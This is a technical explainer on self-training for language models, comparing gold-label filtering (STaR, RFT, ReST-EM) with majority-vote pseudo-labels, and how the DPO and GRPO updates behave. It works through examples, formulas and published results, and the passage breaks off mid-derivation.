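# Self-training with and without gold labels: STaR, majority voting, and how each scales with data

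## Training a model on its own output: what data each method needs

Self-training improves a machine-learning model using data that the model itself has produced. For a large language model, this usually means having it attempt a set of problems, deciding which attempts are worth learning from, and training it on those. Mathematics and programming suit this best because a computer can easily check a numerical answer or test whether code works.

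The alternative to training a model on its own output is to have people write the training data. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, want to avoid this because expert annotation is expensive and hard to scale, and because a model that is roughly as good as its supervisors may learn little from their feedback. In 2022, only the first reason mattered, since the best models still got many grade-school word problems wrong. The second has become more pressing since then.

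### The loop

Nearly every method runs some version of this:

1. Take a set of problems.
2. Sample one or more solutions to each from the current model. A solution is a rationale (step-by-step reasoning, also called a chain of thought) followed by a final answer.
3. Score the solutions, or throw some of them away.
4. Update the model's parameters using what remains.
5. Go back to step 1 with the updated model.

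Yang and colleagues count a system as self-improving if the training loop runs without continuing human annotation. The word "self" is slightly misleading, because this definition still allows a separate program or a second model to judge the output.

Methods differ most at step 3, which selects the solutions to keep. The model wrote everything in step 2, so if the problems stay the same, any information it lacked has to come from this selection. The simplest method is rejection sampling, which samples several solutions, keeps the ones that pass a test, and trains the model on those.

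Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked ways of judging a model's output by reliability. Proof checkers come first, since they accept only valid proofs. Test suites and compilers come next, followed by learned judges such as reward models, and last the model's own confidence or its agreement with itself. Self-improvement loops with more reliable judges tend to improve more, though the survey describes this as a qualitative pattern and no one has measured it as a law. Checking against a known final answer probably belongs near test suites, since it reliably catches wrong answers but accepts lucky guesses based on bad reasoning.

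### What a method has to start from

Many methods need questions paired with a gold answer, meaning the known correct final answer without the working. STaR, a 2022 method that keeps the reasoning that reaches the known answer, began this line of work for language models. The requirement is modest, equivalent to the answer key at the back of a textbook, and for programming problems a set of test cases serves the same purpose. This data can still produce large gains. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero without showing it any human-written reasoning. They rewarded it for correct final results and for keeping to a set format, and its score on the AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

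A gold response is a complete reference reply, usually written by a person or a stronger model, that training treats as the target. Ordinary supervised training of chatbots uses gold responses, and so does SPIN, a self-play method that contrasts them with the model's own replies. A gold response takes more work to produce than a gold label, but it can be used for tasks such as writing a letter, where there is no final answer to compare.

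Label-free training needs only the questions. The usual substitute for the answer key is a majority vote. If $m$ sampled solutions end in the answers $a_1,\dots,a_m$, the vote picks

$$\hat a=\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}(a_i=a),$$

which is just the answer that turns up most often. The fraction of samples ending in a given answer is its vote share. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed the vote as a way of answering questions, with no training involved. They reasoned that correct solutions, however different, should converge on one answer while mistakes scatter. With 40 samples per question, voting took PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The method does need answers that a program can match against each other. Numbers and multiple-choice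 letters work; essays don't, unless someone supplies a measure of whether two texts agree.

Label-free training can treat the majority-vote answer as the gold answer, in which case it is called a pseudo-label. The quality of pseudo-labels depends heavily on the model. Going by the figures from Wang and colleagues, pseudo-labels from PaLM-540B would have been wrong on about a quarter of GSM8K. UL2-20B, a smaller open model in the same experiments, reached only 7.3% accuracy with voting, so more than nine in ten of its pseudo-labels would have been wrong. Another label-free method, included in the survey by Chen and colleagues, prompts the model to check its own solutions and keeps the ones it approves.

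Some systems start from a few seed questions or none, because the model also writes the problems. In R-Zero, for instance, one copy of a model learns to pose problems at the edge of what another copy can solve. Problems written by a model may be faulty, so the pipeline in *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) has the model that wrote a problem solve it again in a fresh context, without the plan behind it, and then solve a reworded version. The pipeline keeps the problem only if both attempts reproduce the original answer. This should catch careless slips and ambiguous wording, but not a mistake that the model makes every time. A further filter removes problems that the model in training already solves reliably, since it would learn little from them.

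Where a method gets its problems and how it checks the answers are separate choices. A system that starts with no data can write its own programming puzzles and still check its solutions by running the code. The code interpreter then acts as an external checker, a program that tests a solution independently of the model.

### Three problems, eight samples each

Suppose a model samples 8 solutions to each of three problems. A gold filter keeps every solution whose final answer matches the gold answer. A majority filter keeps the solutions that agree with the most common answer, if that answer has at least half the votes.

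| Problem | How the 8 samples fall | Gold filter keeps | Majority filter keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 correct, 2 for one wrong answer, 1 for another | 5 correct | 5 correct |
| B | 5 for one wrong answer, 2 correct, 1 for another wrong answer | 2 correct | 5 wrong |
| C | none correct, no answer with more than 2 votes | none | none |

The gold filter hands over 7 solutions, all with the right answer. The majority filter hands over 10, and half of them are wrong.

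The majority filter can't distinguish problem B from problem A. Both have votes split five, two and one, so the winning share is 5/8 in each case and any threshold keeps both or discards both. The filter therefore works to the extent that problems like A outnumber problems like B among those with a clear winner. The threshold works as intended on problem C, because scattered votes are a fair sign that the model can't solve the problem.

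Two standard measures of accuracy pick out the same difference. Pass@k is the share of problems on which at least one of k samples is correct, and maj@k is the share on which the majority answer of k samples is correct. To estimate pass@k without too much noise, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, draw $n \ge k$ samples per problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and average

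$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

over the problems. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n are all wrong. For problem B with k = 2 it is 15/28, so pass@2 is about 0.46. Over all three problems, pass@1 is 29%, maj@8 is 33% and pass@8 is 67%. The whole gap between the last two numbers is problem B, where the model can find the right answer but doesn't favour it. Such gaps can be large in practice. Codex, the OpenAI programming model for which Chen, Tworek and colleagues devised the estimator, solved 28.8% of their test problems with one sample each and 70.2% when it had 100 tries.

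A gold filter can pick the right solutions out of that gap. A majority filter can't.

### Three ways to update the model

Once something has judged the solutions, the method still has to change the model. Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to solution $y$ of problem $x$. The plainest update is supervised fine-tuning on the kept solutions, which means lowering the loss

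$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\ \text{kept}}\ \sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

Here $y_t$ is the solution's t-th token and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write the kept solutions, and the discarded ones have no effect. Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) consider this wasteful in *V-STaR*, because a large part of what the model writes on hard problems is often discarded.

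Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from both. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it for pairs of replies that people had ranked. Self-training substitutes a better solution $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$ to the same problem:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w)-s(y_l)\,]\big).$$

Here $s(y)=\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ is positive if training has made $y$ more likely and negative if it has made $y$ less likely. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is frozen and is normally the model as it stood before this training, and $\beta$ controls how far the new model may move away from it. Training pushes the probability of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down relative to the reference model, and pushes most strongly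 on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

Hosseini and colleagues pair every correct solution to a problem with every incorrect one, and use the pairs mainly to train a verifier, a model that scores solutions. With gold answers, this gives 15 pairs for problem A and 12 for problem B. If the majority answer replaces the gold one, B gives 15 pairs. The "better" solution is wrong in all 15, and the "worse" one is correct in 10.

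Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model samples outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the ones that earned more. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The standard method at the time, PPO, trained a second network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each solution with the others in its group. If $G$ solutions to one problem earn the rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, solution $i$ has the advantage

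$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The update raises the probability of the tokens in solutions with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. A clipping rule limits the gain from changing the model too much in one update, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference model. DeepSeek's original experiments scored solutions with a trained reward model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the simpler reward that has since become common, which is 1 if the final answer matches the gold answer and 0 if not. A label-free version uses the majority answer in place of the gold answer.

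On problem A, each of the five correct solutions has an advantage of +0.77 and each of the three wrong ones −1.29. On problem B with gold answers, the two correct solutions get +1.73 each and the six wrong ones −0.58. If the majority answer replaces the gold answer on B, five of the six wrong solutions get +0.77 and the two correct ones get −1.29. DPO and GRPO therefore train against the correct solutions, which is worse than fine-tuning on the same bad pseudo-label, where they are only left out. Over many updates, training on the model's own votes tends to sharpen the model, moving probability towards answers that are already likely. It can end in collapse, where the reward keeps rising while real accuracy falls.

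Problem C provides no training signal under GRPO with gold answers, because all eight rewards are 0 and so are all eight advantages. A problem the model gets right eight times out of eight also provides none. Only problems with mixed results contribute, and lopsided results get more weight than even ones. A single correct solution in eight has an advantage of +2.65, while each correct solution has an advantage of +1 when four of the eight are correct. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias caused by dividing by the standard deviation. Dropping the division removes the bias but puts less weight on hard problems with only a few correct solutions, which may be the ones worth learning from.

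It is not settled which update works best. In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO beat a version of rejection sampling that also drew its solutions from the continually updated model, and the DeepSeek team credits the graded rewards and penalties. But the GRPO runs used a trained reward model and the rejection-sampling runs used plain answer matching, so the comparison changed both the update and the source of the reward. GRPO also raised maj@k but left pass@k unchanged. *DeepSeekMath* interprets this as the model more often producing answers it could already reach, not gaining underlying ability. If so, gold answers do not guarantee new ability, since the reward model had learned from labels based on correct answers.

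### More data, more rounds

"More data" can mean three things in this loop: more distinct problems, more samples per problem, or more passes over the same problems.

New problems add new questions and, if they come with an answer key, new information from outside the model. The effect of drawing more samples per problem depends on the filter. If the model has a 2% chance of solving problem C on any one try, 8 samples will contain a correct solution about 15% of the time and 64 samples about 73%, so with a gold filter more sampling can make a useless problem useful. With a majority filter, more samples only give a more precise estimate of which answer the model already favours. If the model's underlying rate of giving the wrong answer to problem B is five in eight, 800 samples will return the same wrong pseudo-label as 8, with greater confidence. Another pass over old problems produces new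 solutions, because sampling is random and the model has changed in the meantime, but it adds no new questions or answers.

The three can differ by orders of magnitude in a single run. Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, sampling 16 solutions to each of 32 questions at every step. That comes to about 5.3 million sampled solutions from only 1.6 passes over the problem set.

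A training step is one update of the parameters on one batch. An iteration is a full round of generating solutions, filtering them and retraining, and the retraining alone may take thousands of steps. Hosseini and colleagues ran three iterations, each time fine-tuning the original pretrained model on all the correct solutions gathered so far. To separate the effect of more iterations from that of more samples, they compared three iterations of 16 samples per problem with a single iteration of 48. Their three iterations cannot be compared directly with the 10,400 steps of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Papers do not always use these terms the same way. In *DeepSeekMath*, each outer iteration refreshes the reward model and the reference model and contains steps that sample new solutions. Each step contains "GRPO iterations", which are repeated updates on one batch.

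In practice, the two methods differ in how outdated their training solutions become. A method that samples once per iteration keeps training on text from an older version of the model, while GRPO samples again at every step. *DeepSeekMath* tests this difference fairly cleanly, using the same questions, answer matching and kind of fine-tuning, but taking solutions from either the starting model or the current one. The two versions did about equally well early on. Later, the version with current solutions did clearly better on both benchmarks, as one would expect, since the model had by then changed from its starting point.

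Training a model on its own output is a much older idea than language models. Statisticians and computer scientists have worked on learning from unlabelled data since the 1970s. Classical self-training fits a classifier to a few labelled examples, uses it to label the rest, keeps the pseudo-labels it is most confident in, then refits and repeats. Oymak and Gulcu (2020), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training*, analysed a simple case in which a linear classifier separates two overlapping clouds of points in 400 dimensions with only 20 labelled examples. Three rounds of self-training, each on a fresh batch of unlabelled points, did noticeably better than 20 rounds on a single batch. Part of the gain comes from volume, since three fresh batches hold three times as many points as one. They attribute the rest to confirmation bias, in which a classifier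 that keeps refitting to its own labels on the same points stops correcting its errors because the labels agree with them. New points can break that agreement. They also proved that if no gap separates the two classes, pseudo-labelling with a plain least-squares fit can return exactly the decision rule it started with, however much unlabelled data there is.

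## STaR: keeping the reasoning that reaches the known answer

In 2022, the two main ways to get a language model to reason step by step both had drawbacks. Fine-tuning on worked solutions required people to write thousands of them. Few-shot prompting, which puts a few worked examples before the question for the model to imitate, took little effort but was usually less accurate than fine-tuning on a large set of questions with answers but no worked solutions. *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) combined prompting and fine-tuning. It used about ten worked examples to get the model started and a large set of questions with gold answers to decide which of the model's rationales to train on.

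### The algorithm

STaR needs a pretrained model $M$, a set of problems $x_i$ with gold answers $y_i$, and the worked examples. One iteration goes like this:

1. Put the worked examples in front of each problem and have the current model write one rationale $\hat r_i$ and one answer $\hat y_i$. It decodes greedily, which means taking the most likely token at every position.
2. Keep the solution if $\hat y_i = y_i$. Nobody checks the rationale.
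3. On each problem the model got wrong, show it the gold answer as a hint and ask for a rationale again. Keep the new solution if it ends in the gold answer.
4. Delete the hint from the text of the problem, so that the training example looks as if the model had solved it unaided.
5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model $M$ on everything kept, and go back to step 1 with the result.

Zelikman and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 rationalization. For a multiple-choice question, the hint is the word "CORRECT" next to the right option.

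Restarting from $M$ in step 5 is meant to prevent overfitting. It also means that each iteration improves the next only through better training data. For example, the model from round three generates the data for round four, and a fresh copy of $M$ is then trained on that data. Most runs began with 40 training steps of eight sequences each and increased the number of steps by 20% every iteration, so the early iterations were short.

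### Why the filter is a policy gradient

Let the reward $R_i(z)$ be 1 if a solution $z$ to problem $x_i$ ends in the gold answer, and 0 if it doesn't. STaR tries to raise the expected number of training problems the model gets right:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_i)}\,R_i(z).$$

Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_i)}\big[R_i(z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x_i)\big].$$

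This is a policy gradient, the basic reinforcement-learning formula for making rewarded outputs more likely. The reward for a wrong answer is 0, so STaR can discard failed attempts without changing the gradient. The reward for a correct answer is 1, so the attempt contributes the gradient of the solution's log-probability, which is the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning on the solution follows. Unlike GRPO, STaR never directly pushes down the probability of failed attempts.

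STaR only approximates the formula. Zelikman and colleagues note that it uses one greedy output where the formula calls for random samples, and that it takes several gradient steps on the same data. It also departs from the formula by restarting from $M$, since the model in training is no longer the one that wrote the solutions. Greedy decoding probably matters most, because a wrong greedy solution stays wrong until the model changes, even if the model would solve the problem on a quarter of random tries.

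### Results on GPT-J

The experiments used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The first task was to add two numbers of up to five digits, writing out each column and its carry on a separate line of a "scratchpad". With prompting alone, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right and almost none of the longer ones. One iteration with rationalization raised accuracy on two-digit sums to 32%. After 16 iterations, accuracy over all lengths was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a baseline trained for 5,000 steps on 10,000 sums without scratchpads. Rationalization also let the model learn several lengths at once, whereas without it the model made little progress on $n$-digit sums until it was good at $n-1$ digits.

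The other two tasks were CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and GSM8K.

| GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting with rationales | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |
| Training problems used, without rationalization | 69.7% | 25.0% |
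| Training problems used, with rationalization | 86.7% | 28.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR nearly matched a version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger, which scored 73.0% after fine-tuning on the answers. Some of the gain depended on keeping the worked examples in the prompt during fine-tuning. When Zelikman and colleagues removed them, STaR without rationalization fell to 60.9%, hardly better than training the same model on the answers alone.

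Twenty crowdworkers also ranked explanations for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after STaR. They were 30% more likely to rank the STaR rationale above the few-shot one. They also preferred STaR's rationales to human-written ones by a wide margin, but many of the human ones were very poor, such as one that explains why fungus grows in caves by saying that rivers flow through valleys.

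STaR progressed much more slowly on GSM8K. The best result without rationalization took 36 iterations, and the run with rationalization took another 10. From the 30th iteration on, the team capped training at 7,912 steps per iteration to keep the run from becoming too long. STaR nearly doubled the accuracy of direct fine-tuning, but the model still got about nine in ten test problems wrong.

### The plateau on unsolved problems

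The share of training problems used explains much of the difference between the two tasks. A problem that the model fails both with and without the hint never enters the training set. At the end of the GSM8K run, the model still failed more than 5,000 of the 7,473 training problems both ways. STaR had the gold answers to these problems but could use them only to reject the model's output. Once the model solves no new problems in an iteration, the next iteration trains on much the same set, and improvement stops.

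The usable share can also overstate how well the model solves new problems. On GSM8K, the model solved about 28% of its training problems unaided but only 10.7% of the test problems. This is probably because each iteration retries problems whose solutions were in the previous round's training data, which are easy to solve again.

Rationalization was supposed to break the plateau. It added about 830 questions (8.5% of the training set) on CommonsenseQA, but only about 37 problems (0.5%) on GSM8K. A model can often justify a multiple-choice option once it is told which one is correct, but knowing a numerical answer doesn't help much if it can't find a calculation that leads there. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, found something similar in newer models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They showed each model its failed solution and the correct answer, had it write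 itself a hint that didn't reveal the answer, and let it try again. Accuracy rose by only 4.4% on average.

GRPO has the same problem when every sample fails. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by training a second model to write hints, based on a failed attempt and a reference solution. It rewards hints likely to help the first model later, when there is no hint. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) is closer to STaR. It gives a hint only after an unaided failure, filters the result, and trains on it without the hint. On the MMMath benchmark, this method reached 38.4% without hints, compared with 33.6% for a version that always trained with them.

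More iterations can also make the model's solutions more alike. In *B-STaR*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) note that later methods of this type usually stop improving after three to five iterations. Those iterations are typically much longer than STaR's early ones, so the count isn't comparable with 16 or 36. They ran nine iterations on competition mathematics with the open model Mistral-7B, sampling 32 solutions per problem and continuing from the latest model each time. Accuracy rose by less and less, while the variety of equations in the correct solutions dropped sharply. Pass@k rose at first, then fell back close to the level of ordinary fine-tuning. They suspect that filtering on answers alone favours similar lines of reasoning. Adding a reward model that scored each step kept the variety up.

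Training on new problems might help more than further passes over old ones, but STaR includes only one small experiment on this. Around the 20th iteration of the addition task, Zelikman and colleagues added longer sums while keeping the number of training examples per iteration fixed. Accuracy on the original lengths seemed to improve quickly, and the model solved many 9- and 10-digit sums, though it had never trained on sums that long. Training also became less stable, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify.

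### Starting above chance

STaR can only improve a model that already solves some problems through sound reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-2, an older and smaller model, failed to improve even on addition. They concluded that few-shot accuracy must start above chance, so the model must be big enough to reason a little.

*RL-STaR* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) derives the condition for a simplified version of STaR without rationalization. In its smallest case, a solution has two steps with two options each, and two wrong steps cancel out to give the right answer. A model that chooses correctly 60% of the time at each step gets both right in 36% of its solutions and both wrong in 16%. The filter passes 52% of the solutions, and 69% of those have sound reasoning (36/52). If training copies the kept solutions exactly, the next model is right 69% of the time at each step, and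 the next three rounds raise that to 84%, 96% and 99.8%. The share of unsound solutions in the training set falls from 31% in the first round to 16% in the second and 4% in the third.

If the model starts at 50% on both steps, half of the kept solutions are sound, so the next model is also at 50%, and further rounds don't improve it. If it starts at 60% on one step and 50% on the other, 60% of the kept solutions are sound, so training improves the weaker step. Chang and colleagues proved that this improvement occurs with any number of steps, provided the starting model is at chance on at most one step and beats chance on all the others. The proof relies on two assumptions that don't hold for real models: that each step depends only on the one before, and that a model at a given step is equally likely to make any of the possible mistakes.

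The same team did get GPT-2 to improve on small symbolic tasks, such as converting a number below eight into binary. They first trained it on noisy solutions so that every step began above chance. When they left two steps at chance, it never got near full accuracy. GPT-2's failure in the original work may therefore have had more to do with its starting accuracy than with its size. Newer models can have the same problem. In *AdaSTaR*, Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025) couldn't get any STaR-type method to improve Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, although the methods worked on Qwen 2.5 3B, which is about the same size but has better mathematical pretraining.

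### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Chang and colleagues leave out the reverse of the two-step example, in which the model starts at 40% accuracy on each step. It gets both steps right in 16% of its solutions and both wrong in 36%. The filter passes both kinds, so it still keeps 52% of solutions. Answer accuracy climbs exactly as before, but the model ends up reasoning wrongly every time while getting every answer right. Gold answers alone are not enough to distinguish this run from the original one.

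The risk of keeping bad reasoning depends on how easily it reaches the correct answer. On addition problems, a wrong scratchpad nearly always gives a wrong sum. In CommonsenseQA, a random guess is right 20% of the time, and simple tricks such as choosing the option closest in meaning to the question get about 30%. Zelikman and colleagues found many empty rationales among the correct answers. For example, when asked where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel ran home, the model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and that the answer was therefore "tree".

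Filtering by answer lets through more bad reasoning on yes/no questions. *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2024) tested Llama-2 7B on StrategyQA, whose yes/no questions require combining several facts. The model answered correctly in 59% of its solutions, but GPT-4, given the dataset's own list of facts, judged the reasoning valid in only 19% of those. An answer filter would therefore have kept about four bad rationales for every good one. GPT-4 is an imperfect judge, though its verdicts agreed reasonably well with the researchers' own on 100 examples.

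Stronger models reach correct answers through flawed reasoning less often, but they still do it. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) uses 32 mathematics questions that a weaker model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5-thinking and in 12 of 25 from o4-mini. These questions were hand-picked to provoke the problem, so the rates on ordinary questions should be lower. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that flawed solutions inflate pass@k in particular. If so, a model may be able to teach itself much less than pass@k suggests.

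Rationalization carries an extra risk because the model already knows the answer it has to reach. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They had Qwen3-8B solve 935 mathematics problems twice, once normally and once given the gold answer and told to reason towards it. They kept only the correct solutions and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set.

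- On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the copy trained on normal solutions scored 95.1%, about the same as before training. The copy trained on solutions written towards the answer scored 78.9%.
- On the harder AIME problems the scores were 71.7% and 44.4%.
- On multiple-choice tests there was no penalty.

The instruction caused most of the drop on MATH-500. When Lee and colleagues still showed the model the answer but told it to derive that answer first, the drop shrank from 16.2 points to 4.3.

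This fits the GPT-J results fairly well, since rationalization added 3.7 points on multiple choice and only 0.6 on GSM8K. Koh and colleagues turned it off for mathematics because it lowered accuracy. Addition is the exception, probably because the scratchpad's fixed layout leaves little room for a made-up argument. The test by Lee and colleagues was also harsher than STaR. All of their second training set came from hints, compared with about a tenth of STaR's CommonsenseQA set, and their model was already good enough to have little to gain. Even so, their results cast doubt on recipes like the one in *SkillFactory* (2025), which gives the model the answer to problems it can't solve and tells it never to mention the hint. It then discards any response containing the word "hint", but this doesn't stop the model from reasoning backwards from the answer.

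An alternative to hints is to sample several solutions with more randomness. Zelikman and colleagues found that this produced worse models than STaR without rationalization. The added randomness led to more correct answers reached through incorrect reasoning, and on addition problems the scratchpads became nonsense. Sampling many solutions per problem still became standard later.

The STaR paper does suggest one promising use for multiple samples. Citing the work on majority voting by Wang and colleagues, it proposes treating the majority answer over several random scratchpads as the ground truth, and keeping a less random scratchpad if its answer agrees. According to the paper, this might make it possible to "apply STaR to a dataset of only questions, without answers". The paper doesn't test this, but later label-free methods use essentially the same idea.

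### AdaSTaR: wasted work on easy problems

Even among the problems a model can solve, STaR trains it too much on easy ones and too little on hard ones, because easy problems pass the filter in nearly every iteration and hard ones pass only occasionally. Over ten iterations on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Koh and colleagues found that hard problems were used once or twice and easy ones 10 to 13 times. Across six datasets, 91% of the problems in the most-used quarter were still in that quarter three iterations later.

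AdaSTaR changes the order in which the model attempts the problems. For each problem, it records when the model last attempted it and what fraction of the attempts succeeded that time. The model starts with the problems that have waited longest, and breaks ties by choosing the one with the lowest success rate. The original STaR runs through the whole dataset and then discards surplus solutions, while AdaSTaR stops sampling once it has enough correct solutions for that iteration.

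When a weak model gets a hard problem right, it is often by accident. GPT-4o checked samples from four datasets and flagged flawed reasoning about 9% more often when hard problems were favoured. AdaSTaR therefore favours them less while the model is weak. If training accuracy is $\alpha$, it updates the records for only a fraction $\alpha^2$ of the problems just attempted, starting with the highest-priority ones. At 50% accuracy, that is a quarter of them. The rest keep their old place in the queue, so easier problems come up again sooner. Without this adjustment, average accuracy over the six datasets fell from 77.8% to 68.3%, below the 75.9% of the version of STaR that AdaSTaR builds on.

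With the brake on, AdaSTaR had the best accuracy on all six datasets, tying on GSM8K, and used 58.6% less training compute on average than the most accurate competing method. The compute savings are more convincing than the accuracy gains, because they ranged from 19% to 94%, while some of the accuracy gains were tiny (73.8% against 73.2% on ARC-Challenge) and every run used the same random seed.

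In the same experiments, the results for plain STaR were less favorable on a newer model, Llama 3.2 3B. The table shows the results on CommonsenseQA, with compute in petaFLOPs ($10^{15}$ arithmetic operations).

| Llama 3.2 3B on CommonsenseQA | Accuracy | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on answers alone | 71.8% | 24 |
| STaR | 72.2% | 2,878 |
| AdaSTaR | 78.0% | 779 |

STaR's advantage over direct fine-tuning fell from 12.5 points on GPT-J to 0.4 points, and STaR used 120 times as much compute for that smaller gain. The advantage held up better on ARC-Challenge, where STaR scored 71.6% and direct fine-tuning scored 61.4%.

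Restarting from the original model in every iteration was part of the trouble. When Koh and colleagues continued from the latest model instead, average accuracy across their experiments rose from 73.6% to 79.0% and compute fell by 16%. For the variant that trains on every correct solution in each iteration, accuracy rose from 67.8% to 78.8% and compute fell by 38%.

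## Rejection sampling at larger scale: RFT and ReST-EM

In each iteration, STaR adds at most one rationale per problem to its training set. Two methods from 2023, RFT and ReST-EM, instead sample dozens of solutions to each problem and train on many of the correct ones.

The variety comes from sampling at a non-zero temperature $T$. If a model gives the possible next tokens the scores $z_1, z_2, \dots$, it picks token $i$ with probability

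$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

As $T$ approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding. If two candidate tokens have scores that differ by 2, the weaker one has a 12% chance of being chosen at $T=1$, 5% at $T=0.7$ and 2% at $T=0.5$. Over a few hundred tokens, even small chances lead to many different solutions.

Sampling this way lets a model occasionally solve a problem that it gets wrong with greedy decoding, and find several routes to the same answer. But it also fills the training set with solutions to easy problems. With 32 samples, a problem the model solves 90% of the time gives about 29 correct solutions on average, while one it solves 2% of the time gives about 0.6. Both methods therefore limit how many solutions they keep per problem.

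### RFT: one round of sampling

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, introduced rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT) and tested it on GSM8K with Meta's LLaMA models. It has a single round:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on the 7,473 human-written training solutions.
2. Sample $k$ solutions to each training question from the fine-tuned model, at temperature 0.7.
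3. Discard any solution with a wrong final answer or, according to a Python check, a wrong calculation.
4. Of the solutions that use the same list of equations, keep one.
5. Add what remains to the human solutions, and fine-tune the original pretrained model on the combined set.

RFT requires more than STaR because step 1 needs a gold response to every question, not just a gold answer. The table shows the results with $k=100$. The pooled row uses samples from all five models.

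| GSM8K | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 2 13B | LLaMA 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on human solutions | 35.9% | 41.6% | 43.0% | 50.0% | 54.6% |
| RFT on the model's own samples | 41.7% | 47.5% | 49.1% | 54.8% | 54.5% |
| RFT on pooled samples | 49.1% | 51.2% | 51.4% | 55.3% | 57.9% |
| Different reasoning paths found, on average | 5.3 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 2.8 |
| Share of samples that were correct | 53% | 61% | 63% | 72% | 89% |

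Yuan and colleagues found that accuracy depends on the number of distinct reasoning paths, not the number of correct samples. When they skipped step 4 and trained on every correct solution, accuracy was about the same or slightly worse. Their definition of "distinct" is broad, since it treats 3+4=7 and 4+3=7 as different equations.

Distinct paths become harder to find as sampling increases. Going from 25 to 100 samples less than doubled LLaMA 7B's distinct paths per question, from 2.93 to 5.25 (counting the human solution). Each doubling of $k$ also added less accuracy than the one before. But each doubling of the number of human-solved questions added roughly the same number of points, with smaller gains for better models. Yuan and colleagues attribute this difference to extra paths bringing no new questions.

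The 33B model didn't improve when trained on its own samples because it had largely memorized the training set. It got 89 of every 100 attempts right, but nearly all the correct attempts repeated the same few solutions. Raising the temperature to 1.0 increased the number of distinct paths to 4.77, though the team didn't report training on them. Training on pooled samples improved the 33B model by 3.3 points, and most of the variety in the pool came from smaller models. So the 33B model could still learn from varied solutions but couldn't produce enough of them itself. A 65B model didn't improve even with samples pooled from the four smaller models.

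### ReST-EM as expectation-maximization

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a repeated procedure called ReST-EM. It derived the procedure from expectation-maximization (EM), a standard statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden, which here is the reasoning that leads to a correct answer.

Let $r(x,y)$ be 1 if solution $y$ to problem $x$ is correct and 0 otherwise. The chance that the model solves the problem is

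$$Z_\theta(x)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y).$$

The sum runs over every possible solution, so no one can compute it directly. EM works with a lower bound instead. For any distribution $q$ over correct solutions, Jensen's inequality gives

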